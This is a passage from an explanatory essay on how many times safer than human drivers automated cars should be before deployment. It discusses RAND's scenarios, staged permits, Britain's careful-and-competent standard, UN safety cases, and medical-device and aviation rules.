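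Waiting can make up for the 6,000 lives lost only if early deployment would have slowed the cars' improvement. If companies reach a ratio of 10 in three years either way, the country saves 3,600 lives a year from then on under both policies, and waiting does not recover the 6,000. If early deployment delays the tenfold cars, waiting gains 1,600 lives for each year of delay. Waiting then saves more lives overall only if the delay is longer than 3.75 years, which would put the cars' arrival almost seven years from now instead of three.

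### RAND's early and late scenarios

The best-known study of this tradeoff is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They compared a policy that lets people buy automated cars once these are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Those figures mean 1.1, 4 and 10 times as safe, so the strictest policy is a tenfold rule. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long term under any of the conditions they explored. At best the totals were similar, and in some cases waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

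RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios in detail.

| | Early deployment | Late deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety ratio at that point | 1.1 | about 10 |
| Cars reach a ratio of about 10 | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

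A rough calculation shows where the difference comes from. It assumes 40,000 deaths a year without automation, adoption that rises in a straight line and levels off at 80%, and early cars that improve steadily until 2035. Early deployment then saves 840,000 lives and late deployment 432,000, a ratio close to RAND's. Only about 57,000 of those lives are saved before 2035. About 70% of the gap opens after 2040. The cars in both scenarios are equally safe by then, but the early ones have had 20 years to start replacing human drivers. The result depends mostly on the length of the wait and on how slowly people change cars.

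Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that users of their model supply the assumptions, including how fast automated cars will spread and improve, how much travel will grow, and how safe ordinary cars will become. The model calculates the resulting deaths but does not predict how fast automated cars will spread or improve. Agreement among hundreds of scenarios shows that a result holds under many different assumptions, but it is not evidence that any of them is right.

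The most important assumption is that automated cars need widespread use to improve quickly. Kalra and Groves found that waiting might break even if the cars could improve quickly without it, but they thought this implausible. It looks less implausible now that Waymo has measured a ratio of 19 for serious-injury crashes after 271.3 million miles, less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. However, Waymo drove those miles on public roads, so its progress supports starting small. A rule that kept every automated car off the road until it reached a ratio of ten would have prevented that progress.

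RAND's scenarios also treat the cars' true safety as known, whereas a regulator has only an estimate. If estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, a car estimated to be 1.1 times as safe as a human driver has a 95% lower bound of 0.55 times as safe, which would make it 1.8 times as dangerous. Kalra said that nobody had an accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. RAND disclosed that her husband ran Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said that he and his employers had no influence on the report.

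Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) quotes the two researchers' conclusion that allowing cars just better than the average driver "may be too permissive given social expectations", while waiting for a manyfold improvement may do too much harm. They suggested a middle ground but did not say how many times safer than a human driver the cars should be.

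### Backlash, consent and the pressure to improve

Kalra and Groves worried that a crash could turn the public against the technology. Groves warned that an unprepared public might put it "on ice for 20 years", according to *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, a news story that Consumer Watchdog reposted. In the opening example, a 20-year halt would prevent ten-times-safer cars from saving 72,000 lives, twelve times the 6,000 that early deployment saves. Waiting would therefore save more lives if early deployment raised the chance of such a halt by more than about 8 percentage points.

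Nobody can estimate that chance well, but past crashes have done less damage than Groves feared. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* notes that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman 20 feet in 2023. Cruise no longer exists, but its competitors kept expanding.

A different reply is that early deployment endangers people who never agreed to it. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) objects to putting today's road users in extra danger to make tomorrow's safer. This is a strong objection to deploying cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. RAND had suggested in 2016 that such cars might still save lives overall if early use improved them fast enough. The objection is weaker against cars that are already twice as safe as human drivers, because today's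 road users benefit from them on average.

A fall in average risk can still leave one group worse off. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of total deaths falling while more cyclists die. A high ratio offers some protection. With a ratio of 10, a group that made up more than a tenth of the original deaths could not end up with more deaths than before, even if every remaining victim belonged to it. With a ratio of 2, the same guarantee covers only groups that made up more than half. Neither guarantee covers Koopman's schoolchildren, who are a small share of road deaths today. A rule against raising any group's risk protects them directly, without requiring a ratio of ten.

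Airbags show that a safety device can kill people and still be worth releasing. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, cites estimates that airbags had caused 320 US deaths by the start of 2009 and that frontal airbags had saved 50,457 lives by 2017. Manufacturers redesigned airbags after early versions endangered some occupants, such as those sitting in the wrong position. Waymo benefits from comparing automated cars to airbags. The risks also differ, because an airbag mostly endangers people in its own car, while an automated car can also hit pedestrians.

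Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* relays an argument from drug regulation that a company whose cancer drug kills people in a trial can't excuse itself by pointing out that other patients are dying of cancer anyway. The analogy supports demanding evidence before release, but not a tenfold improvement, because doctors can prescribe a drug without it being ten times better than the existing treatment.

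The remaining worry is that companies will stop improving their cars once they have permission to operate. Kalra compared automated cars to new human drivers, whom we allow on the road before they are good because they need practice. Koopman imagines a fleet that drives like an average 18-year-old and makes up most of a city's traffic. Young people are a small share of drivers today and mature within a few years, but an automated fleet might never improve, and recalls would put little pressure on its maker if nobody could find a specific defect. Marco Conner of Families for Safe Streets wants a standard that puts the country "on a trajectory toward eliminating traffic deaths."

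In the example, if a company's cars stayed at a ratio of 2, 1,600 more people would die each year than if they reached 10, so never improving would eventually lead to more deaths than a three-year wait. A regulator can prevent this without delaying the first cars by granting permits that expire and raising the safety threshold for renewal.

### What staged permits recover

To address the harm of waiting, Families for Safe Streets proposes a framework with five stages, from simulation to full commercial deployment, in which regulators decide when a company moves to the next one. Changing Lanes presents the supervised pilots, with example thresholds of 2 and 4, as the reply to RAND. In these pilots, cars below a ratio of ten could still save some lives and gain experience, and newer companies would have a way to catch up with Waymo.

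Pilot programs preserve the chance to learn, but they save lives only in proportion to the driving they cover. If a regulator allowed cars with a ratio of 2 to do 1% of all driving instead of 10%, they would save 200 lives a year in the example, or 600 over the three-year wait. The other 5,400 people the cars would have saved at 10% would still die. No company is close to the 1% limit today, since 1% of American driving is about 33 billion miles a year. For now, a generous cap on pilot programs would cause almost no additional deaths.

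Waiting for ten loses lives once a company with a good but not tenfold record is ready to grow past the cap. Each additional 1% of driving accounts for 400 deaths a year. Cars five times safer than human drivers would prevent 320 of them, and cars ten times safer would prevent 360. Holding back the five-times-safer cars until they are ten times safer gives up 320 lives for each year of waiting, to save 40 more a year afterwards. Even if the cars improved only because of the wait, it would take eight years to make up for each year of waiting.

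Waymo may already be near this position. The Insurance Institute found ratios of about 3 for all crashes and 5 for injury crashes. If the pilot thresholds apply to the same harms as the full rule, Waymo would pass the threshold of 2 but fail the threshold of 4, because its ratio for all crashes is too low. If a regulator tested each city separately, Waymo would fail even the threshold of 2 in San Francisco, where the Institute's figures give a ratio of 1.5. Waymo would have to return to an early pilot stage, although it already carries paying passengers in several cities and all the large studies found it safer than human drivers.

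Regulators can grant permission in stages without requiring a company to be some multiple safer than human drivers. California already issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. In June 2025, 30 companies were at the first stage, 6 at the second and 3 at the third, according to *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework*, a proposal from San Francisco's county transportation authority. The authority wants companies to be able to move back through the stages as well as forward. That would let a regulator respond to flooded roads or construction zones without waiting for a change in how the company's average safety compares with that of human drivers. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did not require companies to report the miles they drove under deployment permits, so it could not have used those reports to enforce a multiple.

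### What regulators require

None of the authorities below requires a system to be ten times safer than a person.

| Authority | Kind of standard | What the system has to match or beat |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Model human, plus better road safety overall | A careful and competent driver |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Model human, supported by a safety case | A competent and careful driver |
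| German ethics commission, 2017 | Ratio above 1 | Human driving |
| US federal road safety rules | No general threshold for automated driving | Nothing |
| US medical-device review | Comparison with another device, or benefits weighed against risks | Usually an earlier device |
| Aviation | Absolute limits on failures | A fixed rate per flight hour |

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a car may drive itself. The principles must aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for Britain's roads to be safer with the cars than without them. The second aim covers total harm, including harm from any extra travel, which a per-mile ratio leaves out.

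"Careful and competent" is the existing legal benchmark for human driving in Britain, and it is a higher standard than average driving. In the invented city described earlier, a car that matched the sober, attentive drivers would be 1.5 times safer than the average, far short of ten times.

The Department for Transport published a draft of the principles in June 2026, in *Automated vehicles*. The Act would allow a higher standard, but the draft requires the cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers. Some people who responded to an earlier call for evidence thought this unambitious for a machine. Companies replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or a way to measure one. The department cites research by DG Cities, which found that making the cars safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support. But it chose the lower standard,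 mainly because it expects a higher one to delay the cars and their safety benefits. This is a milder form of RAND's argument.

The department also considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the next few years. Safety varies between types of road, and problems with some police forces' records make local comparisons unreliable. The minister also has to decide before the cars have driven enough to establish a crash rate.

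The draft therefore lists ten principles about behaviour. Cars should obey traffic laws, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, interact safely with emergency services and operate only within their design limits. Another principle forbids any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users, which is close to the Guard part of the Families for Safe Streets rule. Any comparison should be with human drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, in similar places and circumstances.

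Examiners can test behaviour before a car goes into service, as they do with learner drivers. In the Netherlands, the vehicle authority is considering a standard based on drivers good enough to train as driving examiners. The British government expects cars that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers, but a driving test covers only a small sample of situations. A learner who passes can probably work out what to do at her first police traffic break, but a Waymo car could not. The Act partly makes up for the test's limits by requiring ministers to assess the cars' performance every year.

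The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The full set of rules is expected in late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarizes parliamentary papers.

### The UN regulation and safety cases

The UN regulation on automated driving uses almost the same model human driver as Britain does. The regulation had not yet been adopted when the British government described it in June 2026, and the government expected it to take effect in early 2027. Manufacturers would have to show that their driving systems are free from unreasonable risk. They would also need a company safety management system, checks on their test methods, and monitoring of cars in service.

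The manufacturer presents its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case links each specific claim to reasons and evidence. A company might claim, for example, that its cars will not drive into deep water. It could argue that the cars detect standing water and that staff close flooded streets on the map, and support this with detection tests and records from past storms. A reviewer can then ask how the cars judge depth at night or how quickly staff update the map, questions that a crash ratio from a dry year would not raise.

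A safety case can also include a ratio as one piece of evidence, with reasons to expect it to hold after an update or in a new city. The main risk is that the company writes the argument. The company can choose favourable tests, and it will not address a hazard that nobody thought of. Reviewers therefore need enough expertise and access to challenge the argument, and they still need crash data to check its predictions.

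### Germany and the United States

Germany's ethics commission came closest to requiring a ratio. Its second rule, as Koopman and Widen quote it, is that licensing is justifiable only if automated driving promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Any ratio reliably above 1 would meet that standard. Under its third rule, the unavoidable risks that remain are acceptable. The commission was only advisory, but Koopman and Widen report that the German car industry adopted the idea as its guide to acceptable safety. In 2020, an expert report for the European Commission added that no category of road user should face more risk than before.

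The United States has no comparable federal standard. Changing Lanes wrote in July 2026 that Congress was failing to agree on oversight of automated vehicles and that the federal regulator was withdrawing voluntary safety programmes. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but as Scanlon and colleagues point out, they don't have to report mileage, so nobody can calculate a safety ratio from the federal data alone. In January 2026, the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, proposed a single federal reporting standard in *Building Trust Through Transparency*. Regulators would need better reporting before they could enforce any multiple, whether two or ten.

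### Medical devices

Medical regulators don't use a tenfold rule either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices by comparing them with a device already on the market. The developer has to show that the new device has the same purpose and is at least as safe and effective, so a program can qualify without anyone measuring how many times safer it is than a doctor. For the riskiest devices, the FDA requires reasonable assurance that the benefits outweigh the risks.

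A regulator that weighs benefits against risks can accept a small improvement when it is worth having. The Swedish mammography trial's safety ratio for interval cancers was 1.14, so a tenfold rule would have kept the program out of clinics, even though it helped radiologists find more cancers in less time. At the trial's detection rates, a health service that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening for each year it waited, although some of those cancers might never have caused harm.

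The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law, exempts from FDA review some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided that they can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify. The exemption relies on professionals to catch the software's errors, but the Ohio State experiment with nurses showed that people who can check a recommendation don't always catch its errors. A hospital that buys exempt software should therefore test how well its own staff perform when using it, because the FDA has not reviewed it.

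### Aviation's one in a billion

Aviation regulators set absolute numerical limits on particular failures. Under US and European rules, any failure that would destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, which in practice means a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Failures with milder consequences may be more frequent. The rules also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

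European guidance explains where the one-in-a-billion figure came from. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators thought new aircraft should do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, a number they admitted was arbitrary, and divided the allowance equally among them, which allowed each failure about once per billion flight hours.

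The limit began as a requirement that new aircraft be as safe as existing ones. The extra factor of 100 comes from dividing one allowance among many failures, not from requiring the whole aircraft to be 100 times safer. Mobileye's target for cars is much stricter than the aviation rule because it borrowed the figure for a single failure.

Aviation regulators require stricter design, review and testing for software whose failure would do more harm. They don't ask manufacturers to prove a one-in-a-billion failure rate for software, because a programming mistake, unlike a part that wears out, causes the same failure every time the triggering conditions occur. Developers normally trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, then test that code. A neural network that recognizes pedestrians or tumours learns from examples, so no particular lines of code correspond to a requirement such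 as "detect a child behind a parked car", and its developers need other evidence that the network meets it.
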